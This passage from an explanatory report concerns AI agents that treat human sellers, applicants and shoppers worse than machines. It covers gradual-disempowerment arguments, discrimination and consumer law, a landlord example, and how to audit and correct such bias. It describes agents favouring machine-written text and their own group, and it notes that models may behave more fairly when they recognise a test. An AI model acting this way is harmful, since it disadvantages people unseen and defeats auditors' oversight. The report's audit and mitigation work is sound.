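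The argument starts with AI gradually replacing human work and judgment. This can happen even if AI agents don't favor other AI agents, because companies have a reason to replace people whenever AI is cheaper or better. Favoritism would speed this up by displacing people who are still as good as AI. The auction and negotiation experiments support the replacement step for some tasks, but people matched or beat AI on several others.

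Institutions then become less responsive to people they no longer need. Companies currently depend on workers and customers, and governments depend on taxpayers and public cooperation. As AI takes over more of these roles, people lose bargaining power, even if they can still vote and choose what to buy.

AI agents work for people and companies, so when a larger shop's agent takes sales from a small shopkeeper, the profit goes to the larger shop's owners. Some people gain influence while others lose it. For humanity as a whole to lose influence, the owners would also have to lose control of their agents. A milder outcome, in which most people lose influence to a few owners, would require only concentrated ownership. Oil-rich states offer a rough comparison because their governments depend less on citizens' work and taxes. Many of these states are undemocratic, but Norway is a stable democracy,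 so strong institutions can survive even when a government depends less on its citizens.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues also argue that losses in one area cause losses in others. For instance, economic power influences politics and culture, which then affect the economy. This is plausible, and Mallon likewise describes wealth, education, health and criminal justice as interacting. But feedback doesn't always lead to runaway growth. In the example with monthly orders, people's share levels off when k is 0.5 and keeps falling when k is 1. The argument holds only if feedback is strong enough to keep people's share falling, and there is no good estimate of how strong it would be across a whole society.

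The last step, that the loss would be permanent, is the hardest to support. People have often regained rights and income through elections, strikes and new laws. However, some of the forces that limit a bias in one market would be weaker if people were disadvantaged in every market. Businesses would have little reason to serve neglected people who had no money to spend, and strikes would achieve little if employers didn't need workers. Human readers couldn't offset a model's bias if they no longer made any of the decisions. Elections could still reverse the losses, as long as governments continued to act on the results.

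## Does existing law protect people whom an AI agent treats worse than machines?

In most places, a shopkeeper who gets $1 less for every teapot because the offer is labeled as human would have no discrimination claim. Discrimination laws protect listed traits, such as race and disability, and the main US, UK and EU laws don't list being human or working without AI.

### What the laws list

| Law | Where it applies | Protected traits |
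|---|---|---|
| US Title VII | Employment | Race, color, religion, sex, national origin |
| US age discrimination act | Employment | Age, from 40 up |
| US disabilities act | Employment, businesses open to the public | Disability |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Personal and business credit | Race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, income from public assistance |
| US Section 1981 | Contracts | Race |
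| US Title II | Hotels, restaurants, theaters and similar places | Race, color, religion, national origin |
| US Fair Housing Act | Housing | Race, color, religion, sex, disability, familial status, national origin |
| UK Equality Act 2010 | Work, services, housing and more | Age, disability, gender reassignment, marriage and civil partnership, pregnancy and maternity, race, religion or belief, sex, sexual orientation |
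| EU race directive | Employment, goods, services, housing | Racial or ethnic origin |
| EU employment directive | Employment | Religion or belief, disability, age, sexual orientation |
| EU sex equality directives | Employment, goods, services | Sex |

Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a category they belong to. A purchasing agent that pays less to sellers labeled as human is doing this, but the law forbids it only for listed categories. Section 1981 comes closest to covering the teapot sale because it applies to contracts between businesses, but it forbids only intentional racial discrimination. Title II protects customers, so it wouldn't help a supplier.

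California is a possible exception. Its Unruh Act forbids discrimination by businesses, and courts treat the traits it lists as examples. In *Harris v. Capital Growth* (1991), the state's supreme court said any new category must be a personal trait like those listed, and it let a landlord require an income of three times the rent. Being human might count as such a trait, but not using an AI assistant looks more like a choice or a matter of money, so a claim based on that would probably fail.

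### The indirect route

A rule has a disparate impact when it ignores a legally protected trait, such as age, but still leaves people with that trait worse off. The term in British and EU law is indirect discrimination. A screener that favors machine-written text could have a disparate impact on older people if they use AI less than younger people do.

The evidence on AI use is strongest for age. In a Pew Research Center survey from early 2025, 58 percent of American adults under 30 had used ChatGPT, compared with 10 percent of those 65 or older. It is harder to generalize about disabled people, because some can't use a badly designed assistant and others can't write without AI.

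For non-native speakers, the difference may go the other way. In the admissions data that Isley and colleagues analyzed, international applicants appeared to use AI for their essays much more often than domestic applicants did. If job applicants behave similarly, a preference for machine-written text would help many non-native speakers, and their claim would fail at the first step.

Even a large difference in AI use may produce only a modest difference in results. Suppose the shares in the Pew survey also apply to job applicants who use AI to write their résumés, and that AI gives them the same advantage as in the shortlists that Xu and colleagues simulated, between 23 and 60 percent depending on the occupation. With the 60 percent advantage, the older group's success rate divided by the younger group's would be

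(0.10 × 1.6 + 0.90) / (0.58 × 1.6 + 0.42) = 0.79.

With the 23 percent advantage, the ratio would be 0.90. US regulators' rule of thumb, written for race and sex, treats a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of disparate impact. Only the worst-affected occupations would fall below that threshold. The comparison also exaggerates the gap, because US age discrimination law protects everyone from 40 up, and people in their forties use AI more than people over 65.

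### What each side must show

Under Title VII, a claimant must identify a particular hiring practice and show that it causes a disparate impact. The employer can defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. The claimant can still win by pointing to an alternative that would serve the employer's needs with less impact and that the employer refuses to adopt.

An employer would find it hard to defend a preference for AI-written résumés as job-related when hiring a plumber or a nurse. It would instead defend the screener as a whole, arguing that it finds good candidates quickly. The claimant could reply that the screener works as well when instructed to ignore who wrote a résumé. That instruction reduced the bias in tests by Xu and colleagues, so it could serve as the alternative practice if the screener does work as well with it.

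Age claims are more difficult. Employers can defend a practice by showing that it rests on a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier than showing business necessity. Two federal appeals courts have also ruled that job applicants, unlike existing employees, can't bring disparate impact claims under the age discrimination act. Older people therefore have one of the weaker claims, even though they show the clearest gap in AI use.

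In Britain and the EU, a claimant must first show that a rule or practice puts people with a protected trait at a particular disadvantage. The defendant must then show that the practice is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. EU law protects older and disabled people only at work, so someone whom a shop's AI agent treats badly because of their age would have to rely on national law.

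British and EU law can also protect people who don't have the protected trait. In *CHEZ* (2015), an electricity company had put the meters in a mainly Roma district on poles, six or seven meters up, where customers couldn't read them. A non-Roma shopkeeper there complained, and the EU's highest court ruled that the race directive could protect her too. Since 2024, the Equality Act has had a similar rule for anyone who suffers substantively the same disadvantage as the protected group. A 30-year-old who writes without AI might therefore be able to challenge a screener that disadvantages older people. The argument is untested, and a court might not treat choosing not to use AI as the same disadvantage as being unable to use it.

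### US federal rules in late 2026

An April 2025 executive order told US agencies to stop using disparate impact as far as possible. The laws haven't changed, but anyone bringing a disparate impact claim will get much less help from the federal government.

In September 2025, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency in charge of employment discrimination, ordered its staff to close charges based only on disparate impact and notify the workers that they could sue, according to the National Law Review. As the law firm Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) points out, the order makes it difficult for the agency to investigate technology that discriminates unintentionally. In June 2026, the EEOC (2026) adopted an enforcement plan that prioritizes intentional discrimination.

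The Justice Department then issued an opinion that the EEOC's disparate impact guidelines were unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race. Under the opinion, an employer would have to show only that a practice is reasonable or useful, or that it serves a valid business purpose. An employer could defend almost any résumé screener this way by showing that it saves time. The claimant would have to prove that the specific practice caused the gap between groups and propose a fairer alternative that works equally well.

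The opinion doesn't bind courts. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), a law firm's advice to employers, warns that workers can still sue under Title VII and that states can enforce their own laws. It also describes a rebuttal by former EEOC officials, who called disparate impact "one of the few legal guardrails" on automated decisions.

The EEOC is also preparing to withdraw the guidelines that contain the 80 percent rule of thumb. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. The law firm Ogletree noted that the government's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. Claimants could still present the same statistics in court, but employers would no longer have the guidelines' familiar warning of possible discrimination.

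The rules for credit have changed more. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the "effects test" from its credit discrimination rule and stated that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't recognize disparate impact, according to its page on the rule, *12 CFR Part 1002*. The change took effect on July 21, 2026. The act covers business credit, so the change could affect a small shop whose loan application loses out because the owner wrote it without AI help.

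Two lawsuits are challenging the new credit rule. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes the one that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development group filed on October 29. If the plaintiffs win, some borrowers may still have no remedy for the period before the ruling, because the act protects lenders who follow an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes it down.

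Housing law is more stable. In 2015, the Supreme Court ruled that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims. The housing department, HUD (2026), proposed in January to drop its own disparate impact rules and leave the matter to the courts. In an August notice, it still described this as a proposal. Kelly (2026), in *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations*, explains that landlords would gain little from the change because they would still have to check their policies for discriminatory effects.

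States can fill some of the gap. Smith (2026), in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*, reports that fourteen state attorneys general announced in September that they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections. But lenders are suing to block New Jersey's rule, arguing that it pushes them toward decisions based on race, according to Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*.

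### Consumer and platform rules

Consumer law doesn't depend on listed traits, but it mainly protects buyers. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive claims and against unfair practices, which are those that cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

If a company advertises a shopping agent that always finds the best price, but the agent pays $1.50 extra for machine-written offers labeled as such, the company could be deceiving shoppers. Shoppers also can't easily avoid the loss, because they can't see the better offers their agent passed over. A shopkeeper who wrote one of those offers would benefit if the FTC made the company fix the agent, but would have no claim under the FTC Act because only the FTC can enforce it. Many state consumer laws do allow private lawsuits. EU law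 on unfair commercial practices has a similar gap, since it protects consumers against traders and the shopkeeper is a trader.

Pricing disclosure laws would expose only some kinds of favoring. Since November 2025, New York has required most businesses that set individual prices using a shopper's personal data to say so next to the price. If a seller's agent used such data to charge shoppers without agents more, those shoppers would see that an algorithm had set their price, but not that people with agents paid less. The law doesn't ban the higher price, and it doesn't apply to a purchasing agent that pays human sellers less.

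The EU's Digital Markets Act has a stronger rule, but it applies to only a few companies. Since March 2024, the act has barred the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, from ranking their own products and services above similar ones from other businesses. A gatekeeper whose search ranking favored shops run by its own AI agent could violate this rule. The rule wouldn't apply if the ranking favored every AI seller equally, including competitors' agents.

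### Rules that guarantee human contact

Some EU rules protect people because they are dealing with a machine, whatever their age or race. The General Data Protection Regulation, in effect since May 2018, restricts decisions made entirely by software when they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly agreed. It must then let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

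An automatic rejection for a job or loan can be significant enough for the right to apply, but the loss of a single teapot sale almost certainly isn't. Where the right applies, a person can be asked to review the decision, but may simply confirm it. The reviewer would also need to know what to look for, because an agent's preference for machine-written text isn't visible in one rejected application.

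A newer right covers financial services sold at a distance, such as loans and insurance bought online. Under a 2023 directive whose rules apply from June 19, 2026, consumers who deal with a chatbot or similar tool can ask for a human before signing a contract, and in justified cases afterward. This would help someone who has trouble explaining an unusual income to a bank's AI agent, but it doesn't require the bank to offer that person the same interest rate as a customer with an AI assistant.

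From August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act also requires developers to design AI systems that talk directly to people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The rule doesn't govern how the AI treats them or help them prove they are human. Such proof could matter more than disclosure to someone facing an agent that treats people well only when it is sure they are human.

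### A precedent from cash

Laws that require shops to accept cash protect people who don't use a technology, whatever their reason. Massachusetts has had such a law since 1978, and New Jersey and several American cities passed their own after cashless shops began to spread. Supporters pointed out that cashless shops exclude people without bank accounts, who are more often poor, Black or Hispanic. A shop breaks the law simply by refusing cash, so the customer doesn't have to prove membership in any of these groups or produce statistics.

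New York City's law, in force since November 2020, also forbids shops from charging cash customers more. A shop can refuse cash if it has a machine on site that loads the money onto a prepaid card without a fee. An equivalent law for AI agents might require businesses to accept offers made without an AI assistant on the same terms, or else provide a free assistant that puts those offers into the required format.

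The comparison has limits. Cash laws protect retail customers, while many of the people AI favoritism could harm are sellers and job applicants. New York City's law also exempts purchases made by phone, mail or internet, and an AI version with the same exemption would miss most of the markets where agents trade. Violations would also be harder to detect than a shop's refusal to take cash, because an agent can accept a human's offer and still rank it last.

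### A landlord's agent

Suppose a landlord in an American city uses an AI agent to rent out 40 apartments. The agent answers messages from other agents within seconds but doesn't answer messages from people until the next morning. Each apartment goes to the first qualified applicant, so most go to people who have agents. Four qualified people who write their own messages do not get one.

| Applicant | Best federal claim | Likely result |
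|---|---|---|
| A 30-year-old who dislikes chatbots | None | No case |
| A 72-year-old who has never used one | None, because the Fair Housing Act doesn't list age | No federal case, but some states, including New York, protect age in housing |
| An immigrant who writes in a second language | Disparate impact by national origin | Weak without evidence that immigrants use agents less |
| A blind person whose screen reader doesn't work with rental agents | Reasonable accommodation for a disability | Strong |

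The blind applicant can ask the landlord to change the usual procedure, for example by replying promptly to emails. The landlord must agree if the change is necessary to give the applicant an equal opportunity and doesn't impose an undue burden. The applicant needs neither statistics nor proof of intent for this claim, but has to know about the delay in time to ask. Disability is already the most common ground for housing complaints, accounting for more than 55 percent of the 20,805 that nonprofit groups and the Justice Department processed in 2025, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance's *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report*.

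Blind applicants as a group might also claim disparate impact. The landlord could answer that agents send complete applications, which take less work to process. The applicants could then propose that the landlord's agent answer all complete applications in the order they arrive. That would stop the agent from putting people last, but applicants' agents would still apply within seconds of a listing. Losing to a faster applicant is part of the capability gap, and the remaining claim would have to challenge the first-come, first-served rule.

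In Britain, the 72-year-old would also fail, because the Equality Act's rules on renting out homes don't cover age. The blind applicant would have claims for indirect discrimination and failure to make reasonable adjustments. The 30-year-old could try to claim under the rule on shared disadvantage, relying on the harm to disabled applicants. In the EU, the race directive covers housing, while protection for age and disability depends on national law. An applicant whom the agent rejected without human involvement might be able to demand human review, but a slow reply probably doesn't count as a decision that triggers this right.

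The landlord would be the main defendant in any successful case. A landlord who uses software is still responsible for the rental policy, and a disparate impact claim doesn't require the landlord to have known about the effect. A property manager who ran the agent could also be liable.

The company that sold the agent might also be liable. In 2023, a federal court in Massachusetts allowed renters to pursue a disparate impact claim against SafeRent, whose software scored applicants for landlords, and the company settled the following year for about $2.3 million. In 2024, a federal judge in California ruled that a job applicant could sue Workday, a maker of hiring software, as an agent of the employers that used it. Both rulings came before trial, so they show only that such claims can proceed. The developer of the underlying language model would be harder to hold liable, especially if the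 landlord's own instructions told the agent to respond to machines first.

The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from December 9, 2026, explicitly include software. They cover injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not the loss of an apartment to discrimination by itself.

Even the 30-year-old could have a claim if the landlord made a false statement. If the landlord's website promised to answer everyone in the order they wrote, the delay would make that promise deceptive, and a state consumer law might let applicants sue. Without such a promise, they would see only a polite reply the next morning saying the apartment was gone.

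## How can an AI agent be tested for treating people worse than machines?

The rejected applicant in the landlord example gets only a polite reply, which doesn't show whether a machine with the same application would have gotten the apartment. An auditor could find out with a paired audit, which compares how matched cases fare when they differ in one attribute. Here, the auditor would send two applications that differ only in whether the applicant is a person or a machine.

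### Paired audits in housing and hiring

For HUD's *Housing Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities 2012*, researchers ran more than 8,000 tests in 28 metropolitan areas. Each test used two trained people, one white and the other Black, Hispanic or Asian. HUD has run national studies like this about once a decade since the late 1970s.

Two people never match perfectly, and testers who know a study's purpose may behave differently. Written applications avoid both problems. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, sent 4,870 invented résumés to employers who had advertised in Boston and Chicago newspapers. They randomly gave half the résumés names like Emily Walsh and the other half names like Lakisha Washington. Employers called back 9.65 percent of the applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45 percent of those with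 Black-sounding names. Because the names were assigned at random, differences in qualifications can't explain the gap.

Most employers received four of the résumés, so the researchers could also compare how each employer treated the two groups. About 88 percent treated them equally, 8.4 percent favored the white-sounding names and 3.5 percent favored the Black-sounding ones. But the 88 percent includes the 83 percent of employers who called nobody back, and those rejections show little about whether an employer favors either group. Researchers testing purchasing agents would learn just as little from offers so bad that the agents always refuse them.

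A name can also suggest social class as well as race. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked whether employers might be reacting to class instead, and found little sign of it. The label "sold by a person" may similarly suggest a small shop with little stock, so both versions of an offer should state the same stock and size of business.

### Heckman's objection

Matched applications leave out some information about applicants, and decision-makers may guess at it. In *Detecting Discrimination*, Heckman (1998) argued that these guesses can make an audit find discrimination that doesn't exist or miss discrimination that does. This can happen even if both groups are equally good on average, as long as one group varies more.

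Suppose a purchasing agent wants a seller who scores at least 80 for overall quality. The offer shows part of the score, and the rest depends on things the agent can't see. The hidden part is equally likely to add or subtract 5 points for machine sellers, and 15 points for human shopkeepers.

| Score shown in both offers | Machine's chance of reaching 80 | Shopkeeper's chance of reaching 80 |
|---|---|---|
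| 70 | 0% | 50% |
| 90 | 100% | 50% |

An agent that picks the seller more likely to reach 80 will choose the shopkeeper in the first case and the machine in the second. Although the agent applies the same standard to everyone, an auditor who used only strong offers would conclude that it favors machines, and one who used only weak offers would conclude the opposite.

In *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, Neumark (2012) simulated unbiased employers and found that this problem alone could produce an apparent gap of about 10 percentage points in either direction. The remedy is to include applicants of different quality. In the teapot example, raising the visible score from 70 to 90 greatly improves the machine's chances but doesn't change the shopkeeper's. This difference shows that shopkeepers vary more, which a statistical model can then correct for. The correction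 assumes that a visible improvement is worth the same whoever makes it. When Neumark applied the correction to the résumé data, the evidence of discrimination against Black applicants became stronger.

The correction doesn't separate an agent's preference for machine sellers from a belief that they are more reliable on average. An auditor could investigate this by attaching a long, verified delivery record to half the offers. If the gap between people and machines nearly disappears when the agent can see these records, beliefs about reliability probably caused most of it.

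### A crossed design for purchasing agents

An audit can use a crossed design, which tests every combination of who wrote the offer, a person or a machine, and who the agent is told wrote it. This separates several causes that would be mixed together if the audit only compared ordinary shopkeepers' offers with ordinary machine offers.

A person and a language model each write an offer from the same list of facts. The auditor labels each text as human-written in some tests and AI-written in others. In every test, the agent also sees a rival offer that never changes, and the auditor records whether it accepts the test offer. These acceptance rates are invented:

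| | Labeled human | Labeled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 45% | 48% |
| Machine-written | 50% | 55% |

With honest labels only, the auditor would see a 10-point gap, 45 percent for human text against 55 percent for machine text, but couldn't tell how much came from the label and how much from the text. The full table, which includes the swapped labels, separates the two effects. Changing the label from human to AI adds 3 points for the human text and 5 for the machine text, an average of 4. Changing the text from human to machine adds 5 points under the human label and 7 under the AI label, an average of 6.

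Part of those 6 points may come from better writing. The auditor can estimate how much with human buyers, as the operator of the teapot market did.

The auditor should vary response time independently of an offer's text and label, sending some offers at once and others after an hour.

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Same text, different label | The seller's stated identity |
| Same label, different text | Wording, including its quality |
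| Same offer, prompt or late | Speed |
| Cost of lateness for "human" and "AI" sellers | Whether the agent is more patient with machines |
| Same two offers in the opposite order | Position |

An agent that forgives a late machine but not a late person is favoring machines, and an auditor would miss this by testing the "human" and "machine" labels only on offers that arrive on time. The auditor also has to vary the order in which the offers appear, because models often choose an option for its position.

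In some tests, the seller should have no label, to show whether an AI label helps a seller or a human label hurts one. The agent may still assume that an unlabeled seller is an AI or a human.

### Selection, price and concessions

The auditor also has to decide what counts as worse treatment. Bertrand and Mullainathan could measure only callbacks, so they didn't know who would have been hired or at what wage. An audit of a purchasing agent can measure whether the agent picks a seller, what it pays and how much it concedes while bargaining.

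An audit that compares only prices could miss most of the harm. Suppose an agent buys a teapot from every machine seller but from only half the human shopkeepers, and pays $20 each time. The average price is the same for both groups. But if every seller's lowest acceptable price is $12, each machine gains $8, while the shopkeepers gain an average of $4, counting those who sold nothing.

*Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) uses a trust game with ten models to separate whether a model discards someone's report from how much it trusts a report it does consider. It shows that a common kind of audit can miss when a model discards reports.

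To measure concessions, the auditor should script the seller's side. For example, every seller could open at $24 and come down by $1 whenever the agent raises its offer by $1. If the agent starts at $12 and keeps raising its offer, they meet at $18. If the agent stops raising its offer sooner with sellers labeled human, the sellers' bargaining skill can't be the reason, because they all follow the same script.

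### How many tests?

Suppose the true acceptance rates are 50 percent for offers labeled AI and 45 percent for offers labeled human. Auditors usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting such a gap (80 percent power) and only a 5 percent chance of reporting one when none exists (the 5 percent significance level). In the standard sample-size formula, these requirements correspond to the values 0.84 and 1.96, and (1.96 + 0.84)² is 7.84.

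If the auditor sends unrelated offers to two groups, each group needs

7.84 × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560 cases.

In practice that means roughly 1,600, to allow for some invalid answers.

Pairs can need far fewer. Suppose the agent treats the two versions of an offer differently in 15 percent of pairs, accepting only the AI version in 10 percent and only the human version in 5 percent. The gap is still 5 points, but the audit needs only about

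7.84 × 0.15 / 0.05² ≈ 470 pairs.

Using matched pairs reduces the number of offers the auditor needs from more than 3,100 to 940. Fewer are needed because matching removes differences in offer quality, and the agent makes the same decision on both versions in 85 percent of pairs. If the agent decided on each version independently, its decisions would differ in half the pairs, and the auditor would need nearly 1,600 pairs.

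The 15 percent is an assumption that a small trial run should check. In the résumé experiment the equivalent figure was about 12 percent, though employers there rarely called anyone. Detecting a smaller gap takes many more pairs, about 2,940 for a 2-point gap if 15 percent of pairs still differed. Testing whether the label matters more for machine text than for human text takes about four times as many pairs as testing for a label effect of the same size.

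### More models and prompts, not just more trials

The 470 pairs should cover many products and instructions, because sending the same teapot offer 470 times would reveal little about how an agent treats shopkeepers in general.

Estimating the bias of models in general also requires testing several models. Suppose the average bias across models is 5 points, but individual models typically differ from that average by 5 points in either direction. Ten thousand trials on one model might establish precisely that its bias is zero, or that it is 10, but neither result would be a good estimate of the average. Testing ten models would reduce the typical error from this source to about 1.6 points, however many trials each one ran.

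Żatuchin calculated how the number of models and trials affects the chance of detecting a model's preference for its own text. With five models writing and choosing, 200 trials per pairing gave a 66 percent chance of detecting a 5-point preference. Increasing that to 3,000 trials per pairing, or 75,000 in total, raised the chance to 85 percent. Eight models with 200 trials per pairing, or 12,800 in total, gave an 86 percent chance.

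An auditor studying one company's agent can test only that agent, but still needs varied prompts. Estimating the harm across a market requires testing many models and estimating how much people use each one. In PowerBench, Martorell and colleagues repeated some analyses, weighting each model by its share of requests on a service that gives access to many models. GPT-5.6 Luna carried 40 percent of the weight.

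### A template with 325,000 trials

AI agents are cheap enough to test on a scale that would be impossible with landlords. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) tested whether personal agents recommend more expensive options to users who seem wealthy. The agents searched fixed lists of 200 flights, health insurance plans or doctoral programs, so only their recommendations could change.

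The researchers invented 32 users, all named Alex, covering every combination of five attributes: finances, job, health, recent life events and neighborhood. Each user made 20 versions of a request, and the agent had 13 kinds of access to personal information, such as a profile or emails. With three types of purchase and 13 models, that makes

32 × 20 × 13 × 3 × 13 = 324,480 trials,

plus a few hundred with no personal information at all.

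Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users for every type of purchase with usable results. The flights Claude Opus 4.8 recommended cost $198 more on average for wealthy users than for poor ones. Some wealthy users might have wanted a better seat, so the most damaging results come from requests for the cheapest flight. In response to these requests, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones.

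The design also helped identify the cause. Hiding the user's finances reduced Claude Opus 4.8's flight gap from $198 to $4, while hiding the user's job increased it to $224.

To test whether the price gap could be due to chance, Priyanshu and colleagues matched each wealthy user with a poor one who shared the other four attributes. That gave 16 price differences for each model and type of purchase. If wealth didn't matter, each difference would be as likely to be negative as positive, so they compared the actual average difference with the averages from all 65,536 ways of assigning plus and minus signs to the 16 differences. They didn't treat the 20 requests from one user as 20 independent users, because that would have exaggerated their certainty.

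An audit of favoritism toward AI could use the same structure with five attributes of the seller: the text's author, the label, response time, price and delivery record. Two levels of each would again give 32 versions and 16 matched pairs for every attribute. With 20 prompts and 13 models, the audit would take 8,320 trials for each type of product.

Even this large study used invented users and options, and it gave every agent the same neutral instructions. The researchers also left out five of their 39 combinations of model and purchase because the models too often made up options or prices.

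### Bias that action counts miss

An auditor might instead look through an agent's logs for signs of hostility. *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents* (Lee, 2026) shows how this can fail. Each simulation had 20 agents in two groups with meaningless names, Kappa and Tilon. On each of 500 turns, one agent could compliment, criticize, cooperate with or gossip to another, offer it an alliance, or stay neutral. These actions raised or lowered a trust score between 0 and 1.

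Agents showed no bias when they couldn't see each other's groups, but when they could, all six models treated their own group better and ended up trusting it more, by 0.014 to 0.100.

The mix of actions gave little hint of this. Llama's agents gave compliments on about 85 percent of turns, and making the groups visible changed the share of each action by at most 0.6 points. But they complimented their own group roughly 91 percent of the time and the other group roughly 79 percent. No model became more critical or gossiped more. Reading the agents' explanations wouldn't have been a reliable check either, since they mentioned the groups on only 7 to 31 percent of turns, depending on the model.

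A paired audit would catch this bias because it compares how an agent treats different recipients. But it could miss how much the bias adds up over time, since the trust gap was still growing after 500 turns. Lee therefore recommends measuring who ends up with the trust, tasks or resources after many interactions. As in the simulations by Caticha and colleagues, testing one agent may not show how the group will eventually behave.

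The final trust scores depend heavily on the simulation's rules, such as adding 0.15 for a compliment, so they don't predict the size of a real gap. The models were also small. Neither group was human, which could matter because the agents Wang and colleagues tested didn't favor their own group over people.

### From the laboratory to the market

A model that recognizes a test may treat people more fairly than it does in real deals. Two identical teapot offers, one labeled as coming from a person and the other from an AI agent, look like an experiment, especially in the same conversation. Auditors can send them in separate sessions, mix them with ordinary offers, and check whether the gap in treatment changes as the test becomes more realistic. The model may still recognize the test.

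Watching what an agent buys is a better test of whether it favors machines than asking it. The models that Bo and colleagues tested said they trusted human experts more than algorithms, but they then bet on the algorithms.

Results also go out of date. Bo and colleagues collected their main results in mid-2024 and repeated the experiment with six newer models in January 2026. Results can change even without a new model. Żatuchin found three runs in which GPT-3.5 judged the same film summaries and chose the machine-written ones 54, 66 and 70 percent of the time. The number of invalid answers rose from 22 to 94 to 142, so auditors should report that number too. Rerunning a fixed set of offers after every update would help show whether an agent has changed. Some of the offers should stay secret so that developers can't train on them.

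The hardest problem may be getting access to deployed agents. Researchers can test a language model directly, but a deployed agent also has its company's instructions, search tools and memory, any of which could create or remove a bias. An outsider can pose as a seller and send the agent offers, but can't see which rival offers it received or whether it opened the test offer. The outsider also needs to have the goods on hand in case the agent buys them.

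### Who could run the audits?

Developers and the companies that deploy agents can see the most, but they have little reason to publish bad results. A marketplace operator can also run good tests because it can randomly vary labels and delays and see every sale. But someone else should check its work if it earns more from sellers who use its own agents.

Regulators could demand access that researchers don't have. HUD's national studies are a useful precedent, but a test every ten years would be too slow for software that changes every few months. Nonprofit groups could send matched offers without inside access. According to Neumark, US courts let organizations that run such tests file discrimination claims based on the results. But a group that found an agent treating people in general worse than machines would still need a law that forbids it.

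Users could check their own agents too. RIT's *New privacy tool helps detect when AI agents become double agents* describes AudAgent, which continuously compares an agent's actions with a company's privacy policy or the user's preferences. A similar tool could record every offer that a café's purchasing agent rejected. One café would rarely buy enough to detect a 5-point gap, but a few hundred cafés that pooled their records might detect one. The records would show only that people's offers did worse, so to find out why, some cafés would have to let their agents receive test offers.

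## Which changes to models and marketplaces would reduce the disadvantage?

An audit that shows why people's offers do worse also shows which remedy to try. In the invented teapot market, shopkeepers got $4 less than sellers' agents. Weaker writing cost them $1, the purchasing agents' preference for machine-like text $0.50, slow replies $1.50 and the "human" label $1. A waiting period would help with slow replies but not with the label, which would have to be removed separately.

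### Rewriting every offer in one style

The market's operator could have one language model rewrite all offers, including the machine-written ones, before any purchasing agent reads them. This should recover the $0.50 and much of the $1. The rewriting model can't mention free delivery if the shopkeeper left it out, but a form with a field for delivery would prompt the shopkeeper to include it.

The closest experiment, Mahbub and Feng's *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025), gave mixed results. It had five models judge pairs of answers to reading-comprehension questions, each pair containing the judge's own answer and a rival's. When the judge's answer was wrong and the rival's was right, judges chose the rival's more often if another model had replaced two words of the judge's answer with synonyms. Human raters found the edited answers as good as the originals, so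 the edits probably worked by making the answers harder for the judge to recognize.

The researchers then had each judge rewrite the rival's answer in the judge's own style, but the judges chose their own wrong answers more often than before. With no difference in style left, they seem to have picked whichever answer they agreed with.

That problem may matter less for teapots, because a purchasing agent isn't judging an answer of its own. The benefit is also uncertain. When Roytburg and colleagues reran the experiment with three of the judges, two chose other models' wrong answers at least as readily as their own, so those two had no self-preference to remove.

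Rewriting can also lose facts. *Beyond the Surface* found that rewriting changed the meaning of answers very little, but a buyer would care if the new version left out that a lid was chipped. Sellers should therefore approve the new version before buyers see it.

### Correcting the search tool

A purchasing agent can choose only among the offers its search tool finds. Many search tools convert each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and rank texts by how well their embeddings match the query's. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 such tools on human passages and machine-written versions of them. The tools that consistently favored machine text were trained on examples of relevant and irrelevant passages. In the main training set, the relevant passages were more predictable than the irrelevant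 ones, as machine text tends to be, so the tools apparently learned to rank predictable text higher. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) likewise found no consistent preference in tools without this kind of training.

Huang and colleagues measured bias as the human passages' share of the top five places minus the machine passages' share, giving higher places more weight. With standard training, the bias averaged −0.097, in favor of machine passages. When the irrelevant training examples were passages that answered other queries, and so were about as polished as the relevant ones, the bias shrank by three quarters, to −0.023. A standard score for search accuracy fell modestly, from 0.493 to 0.475.

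An operator can also correct a finished tool. Let n be the average direction in which embeddings shift when a machine rewrites a human passage, scaled to length 1. The correction replaces each passage's embedding v with

v − (v · n) n,

which removes the part of v that lies along that direction. In five search tools, this left between 13 and 68 percent of the original bias. It usually helped with text from a second language model too, so an operator might not need a new correction for every model that sellers use.

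### Correcting the model that chooses

Most fixes for the model that makes the choice target its preference for its own text, so their effect on human sellers is less certain. The simplest fix is to change what the model is asked. Yang and colleagues had models compare two answers on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, one at a time, then took the majority verdict. This reduced self-preference by 31.5 percent on average and required no retraining. A purchasing agent could compare price, delivery and returns in the same way. Asking for step-by-step reasoning is less dependable, since Roytburg and colleagues found that it increased self-preference in some models.

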